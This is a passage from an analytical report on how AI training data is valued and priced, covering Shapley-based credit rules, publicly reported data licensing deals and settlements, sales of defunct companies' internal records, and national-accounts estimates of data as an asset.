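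The method also credits services. Suppose a dataset scores 10, and checking its labels raises the score to 14. The method credits the dataset with 10 and the checker with 4. The ordinary Shapley value requires someone to decide what label-checking would score without any data to check. If they choose 0, the dataset gets 12 and the checker gets 2, but the records contain no evidence for 0 or any other score.

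Copies earn nothing under the new rule if they enter after the original and add nothing to it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial markets. The original data kept its full credit when they added copies, whereas under the ordinary Shapley value its credit fell to a half after one set of copies and a third after two. In another test, they removed duplicates from a set of images of handwritten digits and then added an exact copy of the cleaned data. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copy about 0.14 of the 0.38 available and the useful cleaning step almost nothing.

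Asymmetric Data Shapley was also tested as a way to choose which data to buy for fine-tuning. A language model stood in for people answering a survey about products. In each of 30 rounds, the buyer could choose one of three sets of 50 product ratings, in which 30%, 60% or 90% of the ratings reflected the wrong preferences. On all four models tested, buying by Asymmetric Data Shapley led to a lower final error than buying by leave-one-out value or at random. However, the three sets offered in each round all belong to the same stage, so the method is equivalent to an ordinary Shapley value calculated on the current model. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to consider several combinations of data, but it doesn't show that the order of the stages matters.

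In a better test of the order, the researchers generated extra examples from a dataset the buyer already owned, then used each method to choose among them. The new method usually picked more useful examples than the ordinary Shapley value, because it never credited an example for information the buyer already had.

The order in which data is used in training can greatly change who gets paid. Suppose a base model is worth 10 because it makes a poor assistant, and a small amount of fine-tuning data raises its value to 100. Asymmetric Data Shapley, which follows the training order, gives 90 to the people who wrote the fine-tuning data and 10 to everyone whose text went into pretraining. If the fine-tuning data would be worth nothing on its own, the ordinary Shapley value gives 45 to the fine-tuning writers and 55 to the pretraining writers. The training order explains how the value arose, but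 it isn't obvious why the last contributor should get all of a gain that needed both.

The records may also leave the order unclear, in which case Zheng and colleagues calculate the credit under each plausible order and report a range. In the example with identical data, reversing the order would move 4 points from one contributor to the other.

### Credit in the order of use

An application can also combine contributions while it answers a question. In *FedMark-FM*, Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) design a market for organisations that contribute to a shared AI system without revealing their raw data. One may supply documents that the system searches, another a prompt, and another an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model. Their rule follows the order in which the system uses the contributions, with documents first, then prompts, adapters and safety data.

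In their example, either of two document collections is worth 2 on its own, and both together are worth 3. An adapter is worth nothing without documents, but adds 3 once the system has at least one collection.

| How the credit is divided | Collection 1 | Collection 2 | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Documents first, then the adapter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Adapter first, then the documents | 3 | 3 | 0 |

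Tran-Truong and colleagues give the first two rows. The third follows from the same scores if someone built the collections around an existing adapter, so the order of production reverses the order of use. The adapter's credit could therefore be 0, 2 or 3, although it contributes the same amount to the system in each case.

They prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies a version of the usual axioms plus one more, which gives earlier contributors no share of a gain that also requires a later contributor. The result depends mostly on this extra axiom, which they present as a choice for the market's operator. An operator who wants to reward the document owners for their part in the joint gain can use the ordinary Shapley value instead.

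The market also pays less than the estimated value when the estimate is uncertain or the contributor looks risky:

payment = value − 0.75 × uncertainty − 0.28 × cost − 0.20 × privacy use − 0.75 × risk + 0.25 × scarcity

If the result is negative, the payment is zero. If total payments exceed the budget, the operator reduces them all in proportion. A contribution with a value of 0.10, an uncertainty of 0.04, a cost of 0.05 and a risk of 0.02 would earn 0.041, less than half its value.

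Replacing the ordinary Shapley value with one based on the order of use changed a third of the contributors the market selected but had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the order mainly affects who gets paid. In a test with an attacker who supplied harmful documents, FedMark-FM was 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points more accurate than three simpler rules, including leave-one-out. Its advantage was smaller in a separate comparison with 100 contributors, where it reached 55.0% accuracy and scoring all contributors equally reached 51.7% with no evaluations. The models in these tests were very small. The market divides a budget fixed in advance, so it does not establish how much the data earned.

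### Royalties and prices

A royalty scheme divides revenue instead of a fixed budget. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes many proposals for sharing revenue among sellers by Shapley value, and notes that the idea also appears in the debate about AI and copyright. In a 2024 proposal by Jiachen Wang and others, a combination of works scores highly if a model trained on it would be likely to generate a given output. Royalties are then divided separately for each output, so most of the royalties from a picture that resembles one painter's work would go to that painter.

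Tracing the money from each output back to the data would solve how to weight different applications, because the price of each output provides the weight. But many customers pay a monthly fee rather than a price per output. If someone pays $20 and gets 400 answers, an equal split assigns 5 cents to each, although three of the answers may be the only reason they subscribed.

Calculating a separate division for each output would also be expensive. At the speed and prices that Choe and colleagues reported, comparing 256 outputs with a training set as large as Llama 3's would cost up to $120,000, or about $470 per output. Larger batches would probably cost less per output, but a developer would still have to examine a sample of outputs and apply the average to the rest. That sample could easily miss authors whose work matters only for rare questions.

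A rule for dividing royalties among owners also doesn't determine how much the developer keeps. One solution is to count the developer as another participant in the Shapley calculation. Suppose an output is worth $1 and requires both the developer and at least one archive. If only one archive exists, it and the developer get 50 cents each. If any one of ten similar archives would do, the developer gets 91 cents and the archives share the other 9. So a rule that many people consider fair can leave creators with very little because they are easy to replace.

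*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) models a market in which developers buy data from human annotators. If developers pay too little, the best annotators leave, and the quality of the data and the models falls. The paper proposes that developers pay at the time of sale, at a price based on how much each piece of data contributes. Paying more can then benefit developers too, as long as they care about their future models. Dai and colleagues similarly describe original creators leaving the market, but they use a single price for everybody, which can't reflect each contribution.

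An up-front price avoids the work of tracing revenue. It also moves the risk to the buyer, who has to pay even if the application fails, and the seller earns nothing from unforeseen uses. If a dataset has one expected use worth $10 and later turns out to have five such uses, a seller who accepted $10 gets a fifth of what a royalty on every use would have paid.

### Seventy-three public deals

Actual contracts look little like these proposals, according to Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. By generators they mean the people who create the data. They collected 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025 and argue that the creators lose value at each step from raw data to model weights to synthetic output. They call this the "economic data processing inequality", after the information theory theorem that processing a signal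 can't add information to it. In their version, processing makes data technically more useful but removes the creators' economic claim to it.

Of the 73 deals, 16 had disclosed amounts and only six included revenue sharing with creators. One of those six had a disclosed payment, which was $2,500 per book. The disclosed amounts in the other deals total $677.3 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals.

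Jia and colleagues attribute this pattern to three faults that reinforce each other. First, records of who made the data get lost. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% had missing licence information and the stated licences were wrong more than half of the time. Second, creators have little bargaining power, because platforms such as Reddit sell access to their users' posts under terms users accepted when they signed up. Third, buyers often pay a lump sum, so creators gain nothing from later uses and have no financial reason to maintain the records.

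The total of $677.3 million is rough. It includes $250 million for five years of one publisher's contract, but only one year of Reddit's $60 million a year from Google. Four of the 73 entries are court disputes, including the New York Times's with OpenAI, and a few others are deals that may never have been completed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours large, English-language and American deals, and that many contracts are secret.

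The evidence for unequal division is also indirect. A newspaper that licenses its archive has already paid its journalists' salaries, and the list of deals doesn't show whether any of the licence money reached them. It also doesn't show what the buyers earned from the data. But public contracts rarely promise creators a share of later revenue, so volunteers who write on a platform without pay probably get no money.

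### A proposed exchange and the objections to it

Jia and colleagues propose a market called the Equitable Data-Value Exchange, or EDVEX. A developer would describe a task, and the exchange would

1. train small models on samples of the available datasets and estimate from the results what each dataset or bundle would add to the full model
2. group the owners of the most useful combination into a temporary union for that task
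3. let developers bid for the bundle, or set a price that depends on the estimated improvement, possibly with a share of later revenue
4. divide the money within the union by a method such as the Shapley value
5. log who supplied the data and what happened to it, ideally through the software that developers already use.

Nobody has built such an exchange, and the small trials in its first step are a weak point. An exchange that relied on the shorter of Fan and colleagues' training runs would have offered the medical publishers almost nothing, because their pages helped only in the longer run.

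Jia and colleagues consider privacy law, data cooperatives and voluntary pledges useful but incomplete solutions to the problem. Laws give people rights over data without setting a price, and a cooperative with fixed members may not match the combination of data a particular task needs.

Competition between sellers is a harder objection. If many people can supply similar data, developers can choose the cheapest, and the price falls towards zero. Jia and colleagues reply that seemingly redundant datasets can be valuable in combination, and that a union can bargain for all its members. In the example with ten archives, the Shapley calculation gives the archives together 50 cents of each dollar if they bargain as one participant, instead of 9. The output is worth no more than before, so the union's gain comes entirely from ending the competition between its members, and the developer pays for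 it. Jia and colleagues concede that very low prices remain a risk for data that is truly interchangeable.

Another objection is that users already get a free service in exchange for their data. Jia and colleagues accept this exchange but think a company should pay users when it uses their data for something beyond the service. This distinction seems reasonable, though a search engine or social network could avoid paying by defining its service more broadly.

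Synthetic data might also reduce the need for human creators, but Jia and colleagues argue that models trained repeatedly on synthetic data can collapse, and that fields such as robotics and health care will still need real measurements. They would also let producers sell good synthetic data on the exchange. The exchange would then have to decide whether the people whose work trained a model should get part of the price when the model's output is sold as new data.

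### Counting the same money twice

The total value of a dataset used in many products should include its value in all of them, but several ways of adding up those values count the same money more than once.

Adding up the revenue of every firm in the chain counts some of the money more than once. If an application earns $100, pays $30 to a model developer, and the developer pays $5 to a publisher, the three firms receive $135, but customers have spent only $100. The correct method is to count what each firm keeps after paying its suppliers, which is $70, $25 and $5. These amounts show who received the money but not who created the value, since the publisher's $5 could reflect a weak bargaining position.

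Another mistake is to credit each necessary input with everything that would be lost without it. The $30 model needs both data and computing power, so each has a leave-one-out value of $30. One report could credit the full $30 to data while another credits the same $30 to chips.

Synthetic data can also cause double counting. Suppose model A learns from people's writing, and its output then trains model B. If B's revenue is credited in full to both the synthetic data and the original writing, the credits add up to more than the revenue. Asymmetric Data Shapley avoids this if the records go back to the original writing, because it credits the synthetic data only with the value it adds to that writing. But if the records start with A's output, the synthetic data gets the writers' share too.

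Products made by one company can overlap too. According to eMarketer's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, Meta now also uses purchase data and other activity from outside its apps to personalise people's feeds and inform its AI's responses. The experiment on advertisers therefore covers only one of the data's uses. As with the chatbot and the translation tool, separate estimates can't simply be added if the uses overlap. A better feed may also bring in advertising revenue by keeping people in the app longer.

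Suppose Meta earns 100 without the outside data, 130 if only the ads use it, 110 if only the feed uses it, and 135 if both do. Tested separately, the two uses add 30 and 10, but together they add only 35, not 40. To measure the total gain, a company has to remove the data from every product at once for one group of users. A single firm can do this across its own products, but when many competing firms use the same dataset in their products, none of them can run the experiment alone.

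## What buyers pay for training data

Nobody can run an experiment to measure what a dataset is worth to all its users together, but the prices some users have paid are evidence of its value in dollars. The buyer expected to gain at least the price from the data, and the seller expected to lose no more than the price by providing it. How much more the buyer gained is unknown, and a single price leaves out the data's value to every other user.

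### Twenty-four deals and five ways to charge

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled a record of AI data deals from 2020 to 2025. Their chart of sellers and buyers shows 78 deals, but their table of terms has only 24, so their findings about prices and creators are based on those 24. They gathered the deals from announcements, company filings and press reports, and call the result incomplete but representative. Most contracts are secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is representative. Kazlauskas also runs Vana, a startup that pools individuals' data for sale, and so has an interest in who gets paid.

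Some of the table's 24 entries aren't prices for data, such as the $14.3 billion sale of 49% of the labelling company Scale AI, Salesforce's takeover of the software firm Informatica for about $8 billion, and the annual revenue of the satellite company Planet Labs. Adding up the entries would therefore be pointless, but the table is useful as a catalogue of how sellers charge.

| Pricing form | What the buyer pays for | Example |
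|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, track, image or minute of video | HarperCollins books |
| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole archive or feed for a period | News Corp, over $250 million for five years |
| Service | Work on existing data, such as labelling | Scale AI |
| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor, which hires experts to write data for AI labs |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl, the Protein Data Bank |

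Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count free data as a form of pricing because it competes with paid data. A developer who can get a close substitute for free won't pay much for a licence.

The per-unit prices cover a huge range:

| Unit | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A non-fiction book, HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000, half of it for the author |
| A minute of video | $1 to $4 |
| A track from an independent music label | €0.30 to €2 |
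| A stock image from Freepik | 2 to 4 cents |

If a book has about 100,000 tokens, a price of $5,000 a title works out to 5 cents a token. At that rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would have cost about $295 billion. Developers can pay such prices only because they get most of their text for free, so we can't infer the value of text in general from the price of a licensed book.

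Few deals promise anything to the people who made the data, and Jia and colleagues found the same in their 73 deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that 7 of their 24 deals pay the original creators and the other 17 pay only intermediaries. But their table marks eight deals as paying creators if the Anthropic settlement counts, five as partial, unclear or variable, and two as not applicable. The creators who do get paid include journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde, who used their union's leverage to get 25% of its AI revenue.

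### What one archive earns from several buyers

Most recorded licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same data again, and the price of one deal can be a small part of what the data earns. Figures that the companies gave to investors or the press, often in filings, show this for four sellers.

| Seller | One deal | Wider revenue from AI licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | $60 million a year from Google | At least $203 million over two to three years, in contracts signed before its 2024 share listing |
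| Wiley | $23 million | $44 million from two deals |
| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis) | $10 million at first from Microsoft | Over $75 million expected for 2024 |
| Shutterstock | $25 million to $50 million | $138 million expected for 2024 |

The Reddit total comes from the company's listing prospectus, as 404 Media reported, and the other totals come from Quartz. These totals mostly agree with Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table where they overlap. The exception is Shutterstock, whose deals the table puts at $25 million to $30 million, while the company's finance chief gave a range of up to $50 million.

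Reddit's contracts are worth between $68 million and $102 million a year, depending on their length, so Google can't be the only buyer. Reddit's "other revenue", which is mostly data licensing, reached $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. At that rate, it would total $144 million a year, more than twice the annual amount Google agreed to pay in 2024.

News Corp's archive may be the best example of a resale. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list its OpenAI contract as exclusive and cite it as evidence that exclusivity raises the price. But Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, Press Gazette's running list, that News Corp has since agreed to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year. The OpenAI contract was therefore either less exclusive than the table implies or not exclusive at all. The archive now earns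 up to about $100 million a year from the two buyers, and the premium that developers pay for sole use of RL environments is probably a poor guide to news licences.

Estimates of the size of the whole market are less reliable. Quartz cites one forecaster that valued the market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued licensing alone at $4.8 billion.

### A fixed fee for any number of models

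An aggregate licence usually costs the same however often the buyer uses the data. News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI works out at $50 million a year. If OpenAI trains five models on the archive in that time, it pays $50 million per model, and if it trains 25, it pays $10 million. Price per model is therefore a misleading measure of the data's value, because it falls with reuse even though the archive is presumably more useful when more models are trained on it.

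The number of permitted uses doesn't appear to affect the price either, according to *Feeding the machines* (Gebert, 2025), a review of 52 deals for the data consultancy Neudata. OpenAI offered only $1 million to $5 million for the old and current articles of Le Monde and the Spanish publisher Prisa, although it wanted them for both training and looking up news. Gebert adds that their archives may simply be small. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit a market in which neither side can forecast the uses well enough to price them.

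Reddit's results also suggest that licensing fees don't keep pace with use. Its other revenue grew by 8% in the year to the end of 2025, while its total revenue for 2025 rose 69%. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals", and Quartz reports that Reddit has discussed a price that would rise as its posts become more valuable to AI answers. Reddit would have little reason to seek such a price if its existing fees already rose with use.

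### From training to live retrieval

A developer can license text for training a model or for retrieval, where an application looks up the text while answering a question. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 licensing deals, sees the money moving towards retrieval. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. These measures differ, since a contract can include training without emphasising it.

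Gebert's earlier count doesn't fit this history. Of its 52 deals, 40 covered retrieval and 16 covered training, with four in both groups. Since 42 of the deals dated from 2024, training deals can't have been more than 38% of that year's total, even if all 16 were signed then. The two lists probably classify contracts differently. Perplexity, an AI search engine that pays publishers whose articles it uses in answers, signed 37% of the deals on Gebert's list, and leaving some of these out would make training's share much larger. Both lists show that retrieval is now a large part of the market, but the estimated speed of the shift depends on which list is used.

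The compilers also have a stake in the market. Neudata advises companies on selling data, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, presents its *AI Licensing* list (2025) as evidence of a robust and expanding market.

Software can log each time an AI product retrieves a text, so the price can depend on use. Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, signed a deal this year in which Amazon pays according to use, Tobitt reports. The AI search startup ProRata promises publishers half its revenue, though as far as Kelly knows, it hasn't paid them yet. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that opens selected books for retrieval by AI research products. Payment per use comes closer than a flat fee to the sum over users in the reuse formula, but it covers only answers that fetch the text, not those a model gives from what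 it learned in training. As more of the money goes to retrieval, licence prices will become a poorer guide to the value of training data.

News prices may never have been a good measure of the value of news as training data. Fan and colleagues' models did about as well on general tests when trained without data from news publishers. Amazon, which pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, is more likely to be paying for current news than for the training value of old articles.

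### What else is in the contract

Many contracts cover more than data. News Corp receives part of its payment from OpenAI as credits for using OpenAI's models. Credits usually cost the developer less than their face value, and a publisher may not need them all. For example, a contract might have a headline value of $100 million, made up of $60 million in cash and $40 million in credits. If serving the credits costs the developer $10 million and the publisher would have valued them at $25 million in cash, the developer gives up $70 million and the publisher gains $85 million, both less than the headline value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that credits also tie the publisher to the developer, because switching becomes expensive once the publisher has built its own products on the developer's models.

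Other sellers want their data deals to bring in customers. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. Kelly expects more contracts of this kind, with newspapers selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside an answer. In such deals, the cash price understates what the publisher gets. Google's first AI agreements with publishers, announced in December 2025, don't mention licensing. Google described them as extensions of existing partnerships, so no part of the payment is identified as being for data.

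Licence fees also pay for avoiding lawsuits, and this part of the price is the hardest to separate out. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company, and Kelly predicts that the New York Times will do the same before OpenAI goes public. A developer may pay for such an agreement even if the data is useless to it. If a publisher has a one in ten chance of winning $300 million in court, and the defence would cost $10 million, going to trial would cost the developer $40 million on average, so it saves money on any licence below that price. The same archive would sell for far less in a country where the publisher had no case, though it would be just as useful for training.

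### Two prices for a book

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors and publishers. That is about $3,000 a book, which implies roughly 500,000 books. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction titles to Microsoft for $5,000 each, half of which goes to the author.

| | Anthropic settlement | HarperCollins licence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per book | About $3,000 | $5,000 |
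| What the payment is for | Past copying without permission | Permission to train, with limits on verbatim output |
| Use after payment | Anthropic must delete the copies | Microsoft may train on the book |
| Can the owner sell the book to other developers? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement to avoid a trial. The court had already decided that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, so the downloaded copies were expensive because of where they came from. If Anthropic had bought the same 500,000 books, its models would have learned the same things, and under that ruling it would have owed the authors nothing beyond the price of the copies.

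The licence is closer to a market price, because both sides could have refused it. But every title earned the same $5,000, and books can't all be equally useful to a model, so the price doesn't measure any one book's contribution. A flat rate is convenient for a publisher with thousands of titles because it avoids negotiating over each one.

The amount isn't absurd. In the earlier example of a model that learns only from a million similar books, removing one book lowers the score by 0.00004%. If a model's value were proportional to its score, that loss would come to $5,000 for a model worth $12.5 billion. But the example was only illustrative, and a $500 or $10,000 licence would be just as easy to defend this way.

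Neither price reflects reuse. Anthropic's payment doesn't depend on how many models it trained on the books. If four more developers licensed a HarperCollins title on Microsoft's terms, the title would earn $25,000 in total but would be no more useful to Microsoft.

### Old emails and chat logs

In 2025, AI developers began to seek out the internal records of ordinary companies, which had never been on the web and are useful for training agents to do office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trade, gives the example of an IT fault. A ticket records that an employee can't log in, the chat shows engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code archive holds the repair. These records are complements because together they show how people solved the problem. According to the report, Protege, a company that helps firms judge whether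 their data is fit for sale, had handled at least $100 million in data deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

The largest public sale of training data came from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google bid $10 million in a bankruptcy auction for about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and other business files, or under 2 cents a message. Mercor bid $7.5 million. An auction is better evidence than a private contract because it also shows what a second buyer would have paid. But Google's bid shows only the minimum the data was worth to Google, which just had to outbid Mercor.

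Google's total cost is also higher than the $10 million price. According to *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026), the sale agreement makes Google choose and pay the company that removes personal details, and requires the cleaned files to keep the links between records. The price leaves out this expense, which is the adaptation cost in the reuse formula. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug tests, disciplinary records and identity documents after the flight attendants' union objected, and that a judge approved the sale in November. The price was still $10 million, so those files evidently didn't affect it.

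Smaller companies get much less. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup this year, received roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and chats, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting. The broker, SimpleClosure, had handled more than 150 such deals and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal data of Warmly, a startup that HubSpot was buying, but Warmly's founder refused.

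A company that is shutting down has no further use for its files, so its owners will accept almost any price that makes the sale worth the effort. A company with staff, customers and secrets to protect may turn down far more. The low prices therefore reflect the sellers' position more than the usefulness of the data. Some sellers may not have the right to sell. Constantin (2026) argues in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in Europe a defunct company can't sell customer records it had no right to sell while it was operating.

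### Buying data without seeing it

Nick Heiner, who leads the work on practice environments at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if its conversations are varied and deep. A buyer can find that out only by reading the conversations, and by then the buyer has a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the "verification paradox". Training a model on the data as a trial has a similar problem, because the developer can't return what the model learned.

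The paradox distorts prices partly because a buyer who can't tell good archives from bad ones offers an average price, and the owners of good ones are the most likely to hold out. The same happens with datasets of doubtful legal status. If four in ten company archives are worth $100,000 each to a developer and the rest are worth nothing, the developer won't pay more than $40,000 for any of them. Samples help a little, but the seller usually picks them, and the buyer can't tell from a few hundred messages whether the rest of the archive covers anything it lacks.

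Buyers also fall back on what they can see without inspecting the data, such as the number of messages or the seller's reputation. Gebert finds that the largest deals went to sellers with a great deal of data, specialist knowledge or a constant supply of new material, all of which are visible from outside. Relying on these signals probably favours large, famous archives over small ones that fill a gap in the buyer's holdings, though small sellers also lose out because negotiating each contract costs money.

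Brokers offer another way of addressing this problem. SimpleClosure's *AssetHub* page describes a service that assesses a company's files, removes personal details and matches the files to buyers. A broker can inspect the data without wanting to train on it, and overselling could damage its reputation. It also takes a share, so the seller receives less than the buyer pays. A broker can judge whether the files are complete and varied, but not what they will add to a particular developer's model. According to the summary of the magazine's report, no company has published tests that compare training on real company records with the alternatives, so brokers have little evidence on which to base their prices.

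Surge AI goes further in *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, which offers "trusted" labs the full dataset to train on and charges them only if the resulting model does better on the measures that matter to them. Under these terms, the seller of the archives above could charge $90,000 for a good archive instead of $40,000, but would earn nothing from a useless one.

Only the lab sees the results, though, and it can claim that the data didn't help and keep the trained model. Its main reason to be honest is that it wants more data later. At a price of $90,000, the lab gains $10,000 on each good archive, or an average of $4,000 per archive it tries. Lying once saves it $90,000, so honesty is more profitable only if the lab expects to try at least 23 more archives, even if the seller is certain to find out and stop trading. At $60,000, the average gain is $16,000, and four more archives are enough.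 The seller therefore has to leave the lab a large share of the value to keep it honest, and a new customer with no plans to come back can't credibly promise to pay. This is presumably why Surge AI limits the offer to labs it trusts.

Payment on results is the pricing form closest to the marginal contribution that researchers try to estimate with Shapley values and retraining. The payment depends on what the lab already holds and what it wants the model to do, so one dataset could earn the full price from one lab and nothing from another. One weakness of this form is the choice of measure. Surge AI advertises gains on public benchmarks and coding tasks that are compatible with SWE-bench, and a lab that paid for higher scores on a public test could end up buying familiarity with the test. The trial also covers only one model, so unless the contract requires further payment, the lab can train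 its next model on the same data for free.

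## Cost-based and national-accounts estimates of data's value

Most data never gets a price, because firms collect it from their own customers and operations and keep it. Economists and statisticians therefore have to estimate its value from what it cost or what it does for its owner.

### Five approaches and a second use

Coyle and Manley group the common methods into cost-based, income-based and market-based ones. *The Hidden Price of Data* (Veldkamp 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes five approaches. The table sorts these five roughly into Coyle and Manley's groups and shows how reusing the data affects each estimate.

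| Approach | Group | How it works | Does a second use change the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost accounting | Cost | Add up what the data cost, including discounts that customers got in exchange for it | No |
| Complementary inputs | Cost | Infer the value from spending on the staff and computing that work with the data | Only if the firm spends more on them |
| Revenue | Income | Compare profits with an estimate of profits without the data | Yes, if the valuer knows about it |
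| Correlated behaviour | Income | Measure how closely a firm's choices match what turns out to pay | Only if it improves the choices under study |
| Market prices | Market | Use the price of data that firms sell openly | Only if the seller charges for it |

Suppose a grocer spends 4 on collecting loyalty-card records, which add 10 to its profit by improving its stock orders. Using the same records to decide which coupons to send adds another 6. The revenue estimate rises from 10 to 16. An economist who studies only how well the stock orders match sales still gets 10, and an accountant who counts the cost of collection still gets 4. If the grocer hires somebody to run the coupons, the complementary-inputs estimate rises too, but by an amount that depends on the salary and may be very different from the 6 in added profit.

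A dataset's value to one firm is a poor guide to its value to another, so reuse across firms is harder to include in an estimate. Veldkamp (2022) describes a revenue method for financial data in *Valuing Data as an Asset*. The valuer forecasts investment returns with and without a dataset, then converts the reduction in forecast error into a monetary value for a particular investor. Most of the variation in the results comes from differences in investors' wealth, existing information and trading frequency. Selling the data can also lower its value to the seller, which Veldkamp models as if the seller lost a fraction of the data it sold.

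Part of the cost of customer data is hidden in the prices of other things. Veldkamp's example is Whole Foods, which takes 5% to 10% off some groceries if shoppers link the purchase to their Amazon account. On $100 of these groceries, Amazon pays $5 to $10 for the record, no matter how many of its teams use it. Few discounts are this visible, so Veldkamp would require firms to post two prices, one with the right to use the data and one without.

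### How the national accounts record data

National accounts are the statistics from which countries calculate gross domestic product (GDP). Under the 2008 international rules, statisticians counted the cost of arranging data in a database as investment, but not the cost of producing the data. Under the 2025 System of National Accounts, which national offices aim to adopt around 2029 or 2030, both costs count as investment.

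The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the new rules on digital products, defines a data asset as information that is produced by observing and recording facts in digital form and that brings an economic benefit when used in production. Most organisations produce their own data, and statisticians value it at the cost of planning, collecting, recording and gaining access to it. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, also in draft, includes the cost of improving the data but not of analysing it.

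The handbook treats the training data for an AI model as an asset separate from the model, partly because the same data could also contribute to other products. Data that a developer assembles for one AI program and can't reuse may instead count as part of the program's cost. Reuse therefore affects where the cost appears but not how large it is. For example, if a developer spends 100 on a dataset, statisticians may add the 100 to the value of the software if the dataset can serve only one model, but they record it under data if the dataset can serve a hundred.

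Sales are treated differently. Suppose the developer lets other organisations have the dataset.

| How others get the dataset | What it adds to recorded investment |
|---|---|
| One buys exclusive rights for 300 | Nothing, if both are in the same country and sector, because the seller gives up the asset that the buyer gains |
| Five buy copies for 60 each, for general use over several years | 300 |
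| Five pay 60 each for access for a limited purpose | Nothing, because the access counts as a service |
| Five download it for free | Nothing |

The five organisations in the last three rows could all be using the data in the same way, but the recorded amount depends on the price and the wording of the contract.

Much of the text language models are trained on is not "data" under these rules. Novels and films count as artistic originals, and the handbook excludes most blogs, photos and other self-published material. The accounts would presumably value a web archive at the cost of collecting and organising its pages. Common Crawl's costs are roughly $200,000 a year, so its recorded value would settle at about $600,000 if statisticians wrote off a third of it each year, the US government's rate. Most of the language models in Baack's count were trained on that archive.

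### The US estimate

Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), applies the new rules to data that American organisations produced for their own use from 1997 to 2024. The method is to estimate what the staff who produce data cost, and scale this up to cover everything else:

cost = adjustment factor × Σ (employees × average wage × share of time spent producing data)

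The sum is over occupations and industries. The BEA chose the occupations by expert judgement and estimated the time shares mainly from the skills listed in online job advertisements. The shares range from 90% for data entry keyers to 10% for software developers, with database administrators at 60% and accountants at 30%. The adjustment factor is the ratio of total output to labour costs in data processing and programming firms, and covers equipment, purchased services and profit. With a factor of 2, for example, 100 database administrators paid $100,000 each would account for 100 × $100,000 × 0.6 × 2 = $12 million of investment in data.

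Investment calculated this way grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when the existing stock was worth $1,966 billion. *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”* (Fernald, 2026) puts the BEA's figure at about 3% of GDP in 2022, roughly equal to US investment in research and development.

Counting this spending as investment raises measured economic growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14% to 2.21% a year, and raises the contribution of information technology assets to growth by about a third, according to *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026). But measured productivity growth falls slightly, because some of what was counted as productivity gains is now counted as investment in data, according to the BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*.

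The formula does not account for what happens to the data after staff produce it. In the earlier reuse example, a dataset costs 100 to produce, adapting it for each use costs 5, and each use is worth 50.

| Number of uses | Total benefit after adaptation costs | Cost-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 100 |
| 3 | 135 | 100 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 100 |

Cost can overstate or understate a dataset's value, and it overstates the value of an unused dataset by the full 100. These errors matter less for a national total than for a single dataset. In the earlier collection of 100 such datasets, where one has 200 uses and the others have one each, the costs total 10,000 and the benefits after adaptation total 13,455. The cost-based total is about a quarter too low, although the cost of every individual dataset is wrong by more than half. Statisticians who need a total might accept that error, but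 a funder choosing which datasets to keep can't learn anything from the costs.

### What it would cost to write the training text again

The BEA estimates what organisations spent. Replacing the data can cost far more than that when the people who made it worked for someone else or were not employed by anyone. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, writing the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

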